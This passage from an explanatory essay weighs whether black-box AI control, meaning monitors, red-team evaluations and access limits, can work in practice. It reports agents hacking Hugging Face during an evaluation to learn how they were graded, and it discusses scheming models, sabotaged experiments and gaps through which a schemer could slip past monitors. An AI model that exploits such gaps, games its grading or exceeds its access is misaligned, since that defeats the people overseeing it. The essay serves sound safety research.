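# Black-box AI control: can it work in practice?

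## What black-box control is and what it would mean for it to work

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to stop an AI system from doing serious harm even when the system is trying to. The work mostly concerns AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code, searching a company's files and sending messages. AI developers use such agents throughout their own companies, often before they release the underlying model. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, describes this internal deployment as pervasive. An agent in that position might copy the model's parameters (its weights) to an outside server, spoil an experiment or hack the data centre it runs in.

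The fullest early statement of the idea is Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. It focuses mainly on scheming, in which a model behaves well under training and testing in order to gain power later. Scheming makes ordinary safety work difficult because the model hides its aims and may sabotage experiments that would expose them. A developer has two lines of defence. Alignment means giving the AI aims that don't lead it to attempt harm, while control tries to ensure that an attempt would fail, whether or not alignment has succeeded. *Our priority research areas*, a call for proposals from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes the same division. It separates the question of how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, even when they may attempt them, from the question of how to design systems that don't attempt them.

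For a scheming model to cause a catastrophe, both defences have to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one in five chance of being a schemer and that a schemer has a one in ten chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance of disaster by this route is then one in fifty. Control research tries to lower the chance that a schemer gets past the safeguards. It can proceed without settling how likely a model is to be a schemer, which is a large part of its appeal, since nobody can reliably measure that likelihood.

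"Alignment" and "control" both have looser uses that blur the line between them. Singapore AISI notes that much current research takes alignment to mean that an AI behaves as intended, because scientists know so little about what goals a model has, if it has any. By that definition, a hostile model kept in check by a good monitor could count as aligned. Redwood Research objects to this usage because safety that rests on control lasts only while people stay vigilant, and a company that calls its model aligned may stop watching it. In engineering, "control" means regulating a running system, usually through feedback. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves the word for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and uses "oversight" for policy and for finding and repairing failures afterwards. AI control as its researchers practise it covers parts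 of both, since one of its aims is to catch a model after a failed attempt.

### The compromised employee

Redwood Research compares an AI that might be scheming to a compromised employee. Because it is too hard to guarantee that every employee is loyal, the security team at a company that is serious about security lists the attackers it might face, including compromised staff and contractors. It also names a few properties that must hold, such as the model weights staying on the company's servers. The team then argues, for each kind of attacker, that even the attacker's best strategy would probably fail.

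An AI company that practises control makes the same argument about its own models. It first decides which of them might be scheming. Without a scientific breakthrough, Redwood Research would be confident that a model isn't scheming only if the model is too weak to scheme. Any more capable model counts as untrusted, however well it has behaved so far.

The concept of insider risk that security agencies already use can also apply to AI agents. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) finds two elements in the United States government's account of insider risk: an insider has authorised access and does something harmful with it. The harm can be done "wittingly or unwittingly", so the definition doesn't require malice. An AI agent with access to classified networks meets the first condition just as a cleared official does, and it can meet the second by scheming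 or by mistake. Mistakes seem to be more common so far. A prototype at Google DeepMind reviewed a million coding tasks done by agents, and most of the events it flagged came from agents that misread an instruction or were too eager to finish the job (Shah and Flynn, 2026, *Securing the future of AI agents*).

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. The comparison is a better guide to the kinds of harm a company should consider than to how much of its existing security will carry over. Rohin Shah, who leads an alignment team at Google DeepMind, told Fortune that AI is "systematically different from humans" (Kahn, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents*, 2026). Agents may act much faster than a rogue employee and on a larger scale. Permissions are also harder to set, because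 companies usually grant access by role and one agent may do the work of several roles in an afternoon. Four Flynn, DeepMind's head of security, expects that an agent will need access to a database for one task and have to lose it minutes later for the next.

### Black-box and white-box methods

A black-box method uses a model's inputs, outputs, actions and measured abilities, without reading or changing its internal workings. A white-box method reads or changes those workings. For example, it might scan the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, for a pattern associated with deception. Google DeepMind compares this to putting a person in an fMRI scanner, according to Kahn.

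Black-box control uses mostly familiar measures. A company can limit what an agent can access. It can run a monitor, a program (often another AI model) that reviews the agent's actions and flags or blocks suspicious ones. It can also have people check the most important actions and apply ordinary computer security to everything around the agent.

Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, and a monitor that reads it is using a black-box method, because the chain of thought is text that the model produces. This case is the most likely to confuse, since reading the reasoning feels like looking inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also separates the two, placing hidden activations in one tier of access and the raw reasoning text in the next, a step further from the model's computation. *Beyond Training*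 (2026) treats reading reasoning and reading activations as variants of one mechanism, but it too uses "white-box" only for reading activations, which it classes as still at the research stage.

The evidence available to a black-box monitor depends on who runs it. A developer has the raw reasoning of its own models, but its customers may have much less. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic's interface can return the full text, a summary or neither. Google shows the full reasoning in its own console but sends outside programs only a cryptographic signature. A bank that rents a model and the laboratory that built it could therefore both say they practise black-box control while working from very different evidence.

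The text can also mislead. Singapore AISI cites experiments in which models gave a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint, such as the correct option always being "B". This is less of a problem for control, because Redwood Research requires only that a model cannot reason at length and carefully about a forbidden subject, such as how to get round the safeguards, without some of that reasoning showing in the text. A model can misreport why it chose "B" and still meet this requirement, but it no longer does so if it can plan at length without writing anything down or can hide the plan in innocent wording.

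### Why the founders left internals out of their tests

Redwood Research decided that a safety test should not give developers credit for scanning a model's activations, even though a scan might expose a scheming model. It made this choice because of what a tester must assume before believing the result.

One control measure is to have people read the code a model writes and look for deliberate flaws. It works if the model cannot write a flaw that the readers would miss. This is a claim about the model's ability, so testers can check it directly without knowing the model's real aims. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, trains the model to write the best hidden flaws it can, and the testers count how many the readers miss. The first limit of such tests is that they assume the model is not holding back.

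The "coup probe" is a white-box measure that Redwood Research itself had proposed. Researchers write examples of flagrant misbehaviour into a model's transcripts, as if the model had chosen to misbehave, and train a simple classifier to recognise the internal activity that goes with them. The classifier then flags any action that produces similar activity. Whether this catches a schemer depends on how the schemer represents what it is doing. If "this is a dangerous action" is a prominent concept inside the model, the probe will probably flag it. But some other concept might separate the researchers' examples from normal text just as well, and be absent when the model really attacks. A red team could easily build a model of this second kind. To rely on the probe, a tester would have to estimate how likely a natural schemer is to be of the first kind, and Redwood Research knows of no experiment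 that would settle this.

Claims about how training generalises have the same weakness. Suppose researchers train a model to misbehave in certain situations, then train it to be honest on an unrelated subject, and it then confesses to the misbehaviour. They might conclude that honesty spreads from one subject to another, but a model that was scheming from the start could have confessed so that they would believe this and rely on the technique later. Two models can give the same answers in every such experiment and still act differently outside it, whereas a sound upper limit on what a model can do applies to both.

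In a control test, Redwood Research gives no credit to any safety measure that a model built by the red team could evade. This limits what counts as evidence, but it does not imply that probes are useless. Redwood Research calls its method "nearly" black-box because it still allows ordinary training, both for the model in normal use and for the red team when it prepares an attack. It separates "measurable control", which a test can confirm, from "safety-in-practice", which also includes any protection the probes give and the chance that the model was never scheming. It also thinks white-box methods are better suited to dangers other than scheming, since a model that is not scheming has no reason to sabotage the experiment.

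Under this rule, a developer may have a safeguard that helps but be unable to count it. Redwood Research expected this gap to stay small without large advances in the science of model internals. That forecast could turn out wrong, because the science may improve or black-box evidence may get worse. Shah and Flynn already plan for the latter. Their laboratory reads models' visible reasoning today and expects that it may have to inspect the inner workings of models that learn to hide their reasoning.

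### Three senses of "work"

People who disagree about whether control works often mean different things by "works". They may mean that the safeguards pass a test, hold in daily use, or lower the overall risk from AI. In each case, the model must also keep doing useful work, since a developer could control any model perfectly by switching it off. *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* describes the programme as putting safety first and usefulness second.

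A control evaluation tests whether a given set of safeguards would stop a model that was trying to cause harm. In the version Redwood Research describes, the red team works with the actual model and safeguards, and catching the model in the act counts as a success for the defenders. UK AISI describes a more artificial practice, which uses stand-in models and simulated settings instead of a misaligned model acting inside a real company. The less these resemble the real model and company, the weaker the evidence a pass provides that the safeguards would work there.

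How well monitoring works in daily use also depends on factors that a test can hold fixed. Shah and Flynn separately measure coverage (the fraction of agents' activity that the monitor sees), recall (the fraction of misaligned behaviour that it catches) and response time. A test of the monitor mostly measures recall. Coverage and response time depend on the organisation, and companies don't always apply the safeguards they have. Singapore AISI judges that established methods, including monitoring, could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents, and it asks for research into why companies fail to apply them.

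Overall risk is the widest measure, and Redwood Research's argument depends on it. Redwood hopes to control early transformatively useful AI, meaning the first AI able to substantially reduce the risk from later AI, for example by speeding up safety research. If that research never comes, or comes too late, the larger danger will remain even if the safeguards worked. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals and reliably reach them, which people may be able to do at one level but not at another. For example, a company may control its AI agents while the society around it is losing control over how AI affects it.

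A simple example with invented numbers shows how these can differ. A company lets an AI agent write changes to its software and has a monitor read each one. The red team makes 200 attempts to slip in a damaging change during a control evaluation, and the monitor flags 190 of them, or 95 per cent. The company had set the pass mark at 90 per cent, so the safeguard works by that standard.

In daily use the monitor checks only 70 per cent of the agent's changes, because two departments still run the agent through an older tool that isn't connected to it. The monitor also flags 1 per cent of harmless changes (its false alarm rate), and to avoid delaying those the company lets flagged changes go live while they wait for a reviewer. A third of the flags come up at night, when no reviewers are working, and the damage is done before anyone looks. The monitor still catches 95 per cent of the bad changes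 it checks, as it did in the test, but if bad changes are spread evenly, the company stops only 0.70 × 0.95 × 2/3 of them in time, or about 44 per cent. A scheming agent that found out about the older tool would make all its bad changes there, and the company would stop none of them.

Suppose the company fixes all this, and the monitor now cuts the chance that the agent causes a disaster from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The managers are reassured, so they drop a few months of safety work on the next, stronger model, and the chance of disaster from that model rises from 5 per cent to 8 per cent. The combined risk therefore rises from about 7 per cent to about 8.5 per cent.

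## The case that control can work with known methods

Redwood Research thinks that AI systems may soon be capable of taking over from humanity, and that companies should plan for models that try. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, are sceptical about AI takeover and regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. Both groups nevertheless conclude that AI companies could control their present models, and somewhat stronger ones, without a scientific breakthrough if they worked seriously at it.

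### Redwood Research's argument

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made this argument in January 2024. They started from the premise that a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if two lines of defence, alignment and control, both fail.

If a model has a 20 per cent chance of being a schemer, the invented figure used earlier, and an unchecked schemer would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the risk of disaster is 10 per cent. If control cuts the 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 2 per cent. The company could get the same result through alignment by reducing the chance of scheming from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, but it would have trouble finding out whether it had done so.

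This calculation is right only if the second figure is the chance that control fails when the model is scheming. A company might instead know how often its safeguards would fail on average, which is misleading if alignment and control tend to fail for the same reason. For example, a company in a hurry may skimp on both. A model that is more capable than anyone realised may also be both more likely to scheme and harder to stop.

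To continue with invented numbers, suppose half of all companies are careful and half are careless. At a careful company, the chance of scheming is 5 per cent and the chance that control would fail is 2 per cent. At a careless one, the figures are 35 per cent and 18 per cent. The averages are still 20 per cent and 10 per cent, and multiplying them gives a risk of 2 per cent, but the true average risk is about 3.2 per cent, nearly all of it at the careless companies. In a worse case, safeguards that would fail against only 10 per cent of models might achieve nothing, if those models were all schemers. Half the schemers would then get through, as they would have with no safeguards.

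Human attention is scarce, so a company would use weaker models to help watch the stronger ones. Redwood Research's optimism about control therefore depends on its confidence that GPT-4, the leading model when Redwood wrote, was not scheming. Redwood would be "much more pessimistic" if every model smarter than GPT-3 were secretly cooperating against the company, in which case a single alignment failure would have ruined control as well.

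### Testing abilities instead of motives

Control evaluations measure a model's abilities because its good behaviour reveals little about its motives. Developers already run other tests of dangerous abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could copy themselves and survive on their own. While models fail such tests, developers can rely on the models' lack of ability. Once models start to pass, developers need to know whether they could still do harm with the safeguards in place. Redwood Research treats the ability to get past the safeguards as one more dangerous ability to test for.

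The test is cautious enough only if the red team is at least as good at finding attacks as the model would be. Redwood expects this to hold for a while because the red team can spend months on an attack, use help from colleagues and AI tools, and try another attack if the first fails. The model knows less about the safeguards and can't practise against them, since a failed attempt may expose it. It also has little time to think in private, as long as models do their long reasoning in text that a monitor can read.

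A model would also have to work out which of its opportunities were real. A careful company will show it many fake chances to misbehave, so a chance that looks unusually good is probably a test. Copies of the model may disagree about when to act, and they may have no safe way to agree on a plan. These are good reasons to think a scheming model would find its position difficult, but weaker reasons to trust a particular test result. Redwood itself would assume the real risk was several times higher than its tests measured.

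The company also has to decide which models to test in this way. *On requiring very good capability evaluations*, a reply in defence of the proposal, calls this one of the proposal's "trickiest and least precise parts". It suggests erring on the side of caution, for instance by treating every model more powerful than GPT-4 as a possible schemer. By that standard, every leading model of 2026 is untrusted. The rule is safe, but it leaves the company with only fairly weak models that it can trust to help with monitoring.

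### What "no breakthrough" means

Redwood Research compares AI control to protecting Coinbase, a company that many people have a strong incentive to rob because it holds large amounts of cryptocurrency. Its security teams assume that attackers will use any weakness they find, so they look for weaknesses themselves and fix them. An AI company could similarly improve its safeguards by running a control evaluation, fixing the weaknesses the red team exploited and running the evaluation again. It could test the same model it plans to use, on the same tasks.

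A thief who fails to break into Coinbase can try again from a new internet address, whereas a model that fails visibly may not get another chance. Redwood still thinks that AI companies have a harder job than Coinbase overall. It claims that control needs no breakthrough, but the work would take capable people, ample resources and strong support from the company's leaders, who would have to treat control as a core priority.

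The evidence for this step is weaker than for the claim about testing. Redwood says that for every control technique it has considered, there are conditions under which an untrusted model could defeat it. Redwood is still optimistic because, after thinking through many cases, it struggles to see how a model could defeat all the techniques that a careful company could afford. It admits that this belief is hard to justify briefly. Readers who haven't thought through the same cases have to give some weight to Redwood's judgement or wait for tests in real companies.

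Redwood counts catching a model attempting serious harm as a success, so the safeguards only have to catch a scheming model before it causes a catastrophe. Redwood thinks a clear case of such an attempt would make the AI company, and others, far more likely to shut such models down until they had a credible solution.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt by a scheming model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a 60 per cent chance of exposing the model and a 35 per cent chance of failing unnoticed. If the company shuts the model down the first time it catches an attempt, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is 5/(5 + 60), or about 8 per cent. If the company instead corrects the model each time and keeps using it, the chance of a catastrophe within ten attempts is about 40 per cent. The safeguards are equally good in both cases, so the difference comes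 from how the company responds, which a control evaluation doesn't measure.

### How much control has to achieve

Redwood Research argues that control can work for early transformatively useful AI, but calls black-box control "fundamentally limited" for anything much stronger. It expects that as models improve, they will become very dangerous and very useful before they become impossible to control. The danger and the usefulness should arrive at about the same time, because they require the same abilities. An AI that could greatly speed up safety research would need to make complicated plans, write software and understand its own situation, and those abilities would also help it survive on its own and gain power.

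Redwood argues that an AI would become uncontrollable if it were "wildly superhuman" in one of a few areas, mainly hacking, persuasion and manipulating scientific results or arguments. "Wildly superhuman" means that the AI could do something that a team of people could not do, or could not understand, even with months to work on it. Being that good at the board game Go would do no harm. Redwood doubts that the first transformatively useful AI will be that good at hacking or persuasion. An AI that was wildly superhuman at everything would surely have been transformatively useful at an earlier stage. Redwood also doesn't expect an AI to race ahead in hacking alone unless its developer trains it specially for that, since hacking skill seems to rise with general ability, though it acknowledges that it had only a few examples.

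Companies would then use the controlled AI to find better safety methods before they built anything stronger. In an illustrative calculation by Redwood, using a stronger and more dangerous model instead would save at most a year. Suppose that people would need 30 years to do enough research to make all earlier work obsolete, and that AI speeds up research thirtyfold. The research then takes one year, or fifteen months including three months to set up the safeguards. An AI that sped up research three-thousandfold would finish the research in about four days, but the company would still need the three months of preparation.

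Companies may not have fifteen months. Redwood estimates that the leading developers might be one to three years ahead of others who could create serious risks, but warns that a company building stronger models as fast as it can might reach one it can't control in less than a year. On these figures, the plan fails unless the leaders slow down, even if every control measure works as intended.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's argument

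In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Many AI safety researchers took this as a sign that alignment was failing and would get harder, while many security professionals thought OpenAI had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing that September, mostly side with the security professionals. They say that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that known control methods would have prevented the incident.

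They still consider control of AI agents an unsolved problem, and don't think companies can simply apply security methods from thirty years ago. They think the problem will stay manageable only if people invest in it as the agents improve, and are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up. Better control methods will need research, and someone will have to build both new and existing methods into tools that companies can readily use. Companies will also have to reorganise so that their staff adopt the tools.

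The argument depends largely on how companies behave. If a company could have stopped an incident with a method it already knew about, inventing another method may not help it. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want policymakers to make that clear. They also favour standards for how AI companies govern themselves, to slow down an industry that they think still moves fast and breaks things.

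They think that extra money spent on control is likely to do more good than extra money spent on alignment. The incidents suggested to them that AI companies had given control too little emphasis even though techniques were available. When nobody has applied the cheap and obvious measures, a little more money can bring a large improvement. This could stop being true once companies have taken those measures. Redwood Research had reached a similar view from its own premises. It thought that control deserved at least about as much investment as alignment, and that control would be the more tractable way to reduce the risk from scheming for the following eight years.

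*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, gives other reasons for not relying on alignment. The relevant passages are quoted in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. One reason concerns phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't easily tell whether the purpose is criminal. It could judge better if it knew a great deal about the user, but giving it that information would break the principle of least privilege, by which a program gets only the access it needs. Email filters and browser protections are better places to stop the attack. This is a sensible argument about misuse by people, but it only partly supports relying on control rather than alignment, because a scheming model has its own aims and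 doesn't need a criminal to instruct it.

### What they got wrong and what they think held up

In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI's risks to arise mainly when people used it, and less while companies were developing it. That supported their confidence, because hospitals, banks and regulators are slow to trust a new technology with anything important. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation, so customers' caution offered no protection against them. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to the dangers of development and evaluation.

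They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic control precautions. Of their corrections, this one does the most damage to the view that control can work in practice. Their earlier essay held that people could stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic policy interventions. They still think breakthroughs are unnecessary, but they now see an urgent need for technical and political intervention. Liability rules and governance standards may not count as drastic, but they go well beyond what would be needed if companies acted responsibly on their own.

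Kapoor and Narayanan's remaining error was to underplay how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how fast AI could improve at cybersecurity. A model can be excellent at one kind of work and poor at another that seems no harder. This unevenness is also a problem for Redwood Research, which had argued that hacking skill would probably rise in step with general ability. The faster progress in cybersecurity makes that part of Redwood's argument harder to defend than it was in 2024, though it doesn't show that any model is wildly superhuman at hacking in Redwood's sense.

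Kapoor and Narayanan think that the incidents also support what they call the continuity hypothesis. Rogue behaviour became widely known while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were "incompetent at hiding their traces". The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was fairly small. If AI continues to develop this way, society will have time to respond to each problem before a larger one arrives.

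The evidence is encouraging but one-sided. People learn about the agents that leave traces, so the known agents would look incompetent whether or not others were better hidden. The early publicity did help, because it gave the companies and their critics a reason to act.

In *The Warning Shot vs. Doom Balance Is Better for White-Box Control*, GabrielKS describes an argument that stronger safeguards at OpenAI would have been bad, because the Hugging Face incident did fairly little damage and was an effective warning. GabrielKS thinks the argument counts more heavily against black-box control than against white-box control. Whether preventing the harm also removes the warning depends on how the company does it. If it only cuts off its agents' internet access, it may never find out what they would have done. If it also records and studies their attempts, it gets the warning without the damage,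 although the public may not hear about it.

### Where the two arguments part

*AI as Normal Technology* called catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks it discussed, meaning that the risk might turn out on investigation to be zero. It gave the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, someone who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent is mostly expressing how unpredictable events are, and more observation won't help much. The paper put catastrophic misalignment in the same class as the asteroid, and made reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy.

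AI Futures Project rejects the distinction, pointing out that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 per cent and another quarter above 40 per cent. In a separate exercise, two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that even if the distinction is sound, AI resembles nuclear war more than the asteroid. Both replies are somewhat persuasive, because nobody can measure scheming in a way comparable to how astronomers measure an orbit.

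A company can practise control without settling this dispute, because it needs only to think that scheming is possible. But the answer affects how it designs its safeguards. Measures that would have stopped a group of agents that barely hid their actions may not stop a group that plans around those measures. Kapoor and Narayanan may well be right that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but Redwood Research is asking for protection against a more careful opponent.

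They also disagree about what would happen if control failed. Redwood Research fears that a capable rogue AI could gain power and cause an existential catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan do not think rogue agents are catastrophic in themselves. They want to identify the specific ways an agent could do great harm and build defences against each. They consider cyberattacks the urgent case because agents can carry them out without human help, but they also want defences against biological and military risks.

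This is in effect a disagreement about the 50 per cent in the first example, the chance that an unchecked schemer causes a disaster. Suppose strong defences in the outside world would reduce that chance to 5 per cent, which is another invented figure. With a 20 per cent chance of scheming, the risk is then 1 per cent before the company applies any control. Control that removes four-fifths of that risk brings it down to 0.2 per cent. That is still worth having, but it lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, compared with eight in the first example. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were arguing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience was the most neglected defence and must become central. They described alignment as only one part of a broad portfolio.

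Redwood Research and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay also differ on how long people will need control. Redwood Research sees it as a stopgap that should hold until AI has helped produce something better, most obviously a reliable way to align models. The essay describes a world in which controlling AI becomes a growing part of people's jobs. On that view, there is no more reason to expect control to end than to expect accounting or computer security to end.

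*Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that the central challenge in restricting what an AI can do is that it may find strategies people could not have come up with. This may be the deciding issue for control. Defenders can prepare for attacks that they or their red team can imagine, and if models use only those attacks, control can keep improving like any other branch of security. Otherwise, a company may pass all of its own tests and still be open to an attack that nobody thought to try.

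### The critics' reply

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project, describes very rapid progress to superhuman AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained why a middle ground between that scenario and their own view is hard to find. The two sides are closer on control. AI Futures Project agrees that control is an important part of a safety plan, and in its scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. It also accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI remained as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

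AI Futures Project doubts that AI will remain so limited. It expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, producing models that make today's calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because human performance at both is already close to the limit. AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. Forecasting has improved several times in recent decades, and before each improvement an observer could have mistaken the best existing method for the best possible one.

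To explain why this matters for control, AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides the threats to anyone's data into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is enough against everyone else, but ordinary precautions are useless against Mossad. AI Futures Project adds that organisations that really do face such opponents don't rely on computer security alone. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. AI Futures Project argues that, in the same way, the best protection against a superintelligent enemy is not to create one.

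Redwood Research's comparison with a compromised employee is nearly the same, but it emphasises restraint instead of loyalty. An intelligence agency vets its staff and also restricts what each of them can see, because vetting sometimes fails. The comparison therefore shows that an organisation has to rely more on loyalty as its people become harder to restrain, which Redwood accepts for models much stronger than the ones it hopes to control. It doesn't show that either loyalty or control can replace the other.

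The reply is more serious for Kapoor and Narayanan, because they expect control to keep pace with AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong", and uses chess as a warning. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer playing together would beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, according to the essay, the person no longer added anything. Chess is a poor model of an office or a laboratory, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and because people in those workplaces can also decide what the machine can access. But control relies on people, with help from weaker models, to judge the work of stronger models. If people's judgement stopped adding anything, more investment in tools and better management would not restore its value.

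## The case that control will fail on practical difficulty

Redwood Research may be right that AI companies can control early transformatively useful AI without a breakthrough, but most of them may still fail to do it. A monitor helps only if it runs wherever the agents run and someone acts on its warnings before an agent does serious damage. A competent team could solve any one of these ordinary management problems, but a large company in a hurry has to solve them all at once and keep them solved for as long as it uses models that might be scheming. This concern applies even if the monitor is good, the red team was skilful and no model is yet superhuman at hacking.

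### What has to go right

The safeguards have to cover every place where agents run, and they have to be cheap and fast enough that nobody switches them off. Reviewers have to pay attention. Someone must have the authority to stop a run, and the response has to come in time. The company also has to maintain the safeguards as its tools change.

A company can leave an agent unmonitored without intending to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the company may exempt some traffic from monitoring, its sorting rules may send risky work to a weaker monitor, or its records may be incomplete. The paper cites an OpenAI figure that monitoring misses less than 0.1 per cent of traffic. It also warns that high coverage in one category of activity can leave gaps elsewhere, and that developers don't disclose what share of all their internal agent activity they monitor. If a company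 ran ten million agent sessions a week, missing 0.1 per cent would leave 10,000 unmonitored. That would matter little if those sessions were a random sample of routine work, but a great deal if an agent could arrange to be in one of them. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring".

Safeguards with wide coverage tend to get in people's way. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined an AI company that doesn't take scheming seriously but employs ten people who do. They might have 3 per cent of the company's computing budget and very little political capital. Any safeguard they install has to use few resources and be easy to comply with, because the company will remove it if it makes someone else's work harder. Rohin Shah replied that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's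 work harder, and put the computing budget nearer 0.3 per cent. He later said that monitoring that reviews agents' work afterwards was a likely exception, and thought it would inconvenience people only a little. In *Hopes & Difficulties with Using Control Protocols in Production* (March 2025), Fabien Roger, speaking for himself and not for his employer, Anthropic, named lost productivity, price and secrecy as the main obstacles inside companies.

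Reviewers' attention is also scarce. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity reaches a dedicated human safety review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each message to a reviewer state the outcome at stake, include a question the reviewer can answer in one line, and explain why the system can't decide by itself. Messages should be judged by whether engineers learn to ignore them.

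The same work points out that naming a responsible person who lacks the necessary powers "assigns accountability without control". A night-shift engineer might see a serious warning and still need a vice-president's permission to halt an expensive training run. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds in the industry for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so the engineer and the vice-president would also have to decide during the incident whether it was an emergency.

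An agent may also keep working while it waits for a verdict, so a refusal can arrive after the agent has acted and other work depends on the result. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the delay into the time from the action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. A faster monitor shortens only the first. Shah and Flynn would accept delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions and would block particularly dangerous ones before they happen. This is sensible, but the company must sort actions correctly in advance.

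Upkeep may be the easiest of these jobs to neglect. Each new tool that lets an agent act has to be connected to the monitor, and a monitor that worked on last year's agents may miss more of what this year's agents do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends regularly reviewing a sample of the cases the monitor did not flag, to estimate how much it misses. When it starts to miss more, the people who maintain it may have to recalibrate it, add a new check or narrow what the agent may do. They also need to hear about new tools. In the discussion of Shlegeris's essay, Shah described poor information flow as the default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people.

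These requirements also conflict, so a company that puts all its effort into one may do worse on another. Monitoring after the event is the easiest kind for busy colleagues to accept, but the slowest to stop a harmful action. Blocking actions in real time is faster but makes everyone wait, which gives them a reason to have it turned off. A more sensitive monitor sends more false alarms to reviewers who are already short of time. Keeping sensitive projects secret reduces the number of people who may check what the agents on them are doing.

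### The arithmetic

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six conditions holds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All six would then hold at once about 74 per cent of the time (0.95^6). A manager who checked each condition separately would nearly always find it met, but at least one of the six would be failing about a quarter of the time, leaving a gap in the system. If each condition held 99 per cent of the time, all six would hold at once about 94 per cent of the time.

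Overlapping safeguards improve these figures. If an agent does something the monitor can't see, limits on its network access may still stop it from sending anything outside the company. If each condition has a backup like this, and the backup works in four out of five cases where the first safeguard fails, then each condition holds 99 per cent of the time instead of 95, and the chance that they all hold rises from 74 to 94 per cent. Overlapping safeguards are the best answer to the sceptic's arithmetic because the backups don't have to be very good to achieve this.

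Backups help less when they can fail for the same reasons as the first safeguards. The monitor and its backup may rely on the same faulty log, or the same tired team may look after both. If the backup fails in half the cases where the first safeguard fails, instead of a fifth, each condition holds 97.5 per cent of the time and all six hold together about 86 per cent of the time. If the two always fail together, the backups add no protection and the figure is 74 per cent again.

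A shared cause can make all six conditions fail at once. If every lapse in the company happened in the same bad weeks, all six conditions would hold 95 per cent of the time even without backups, but in those weeks none of them would hold. Compared with scattered lapses, this would reduce the harm from an agent that misbehaved at random, but increase the harm from one that could tell when the staff were rushing to finish a product.

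The risk grows over time. If each condition has a 1 per cent chance of lapsing in any week, independently of the others and of earlier weeks, the chance of getting through a year without a lapse is about 4 per cent. A lapse would lead to disaster only if a scheming model noticed it and acted before someone repaired it, and a wrong guess might expose the model. The sceptic's estimate also depends on how finely one divides the problem. Splitting each condition into two, and giving each half a 95 per cent chance of holding, would lower the joint figure to 54 per cent even though nothing in the company had changed. The arithmetic shows how reliable parts can make up an unreliable system, but finding out whether a particular company has such a system would require measurements.

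### What a company under pressure will do

The invented percentages cover only accidental lapses, but companies may also lapse deliberately. In March 2024 Ryan Greenblatt argued about this with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* Greenblatt distinguished what safety-minded people with some influence at an AI company should do from what will happen in practice. He thought they should apply control and, once the company had transformatively useful AI, try to delay going further for as long as they could. He thought they should use that AI in the meantime for work that would help people stop relying on control.

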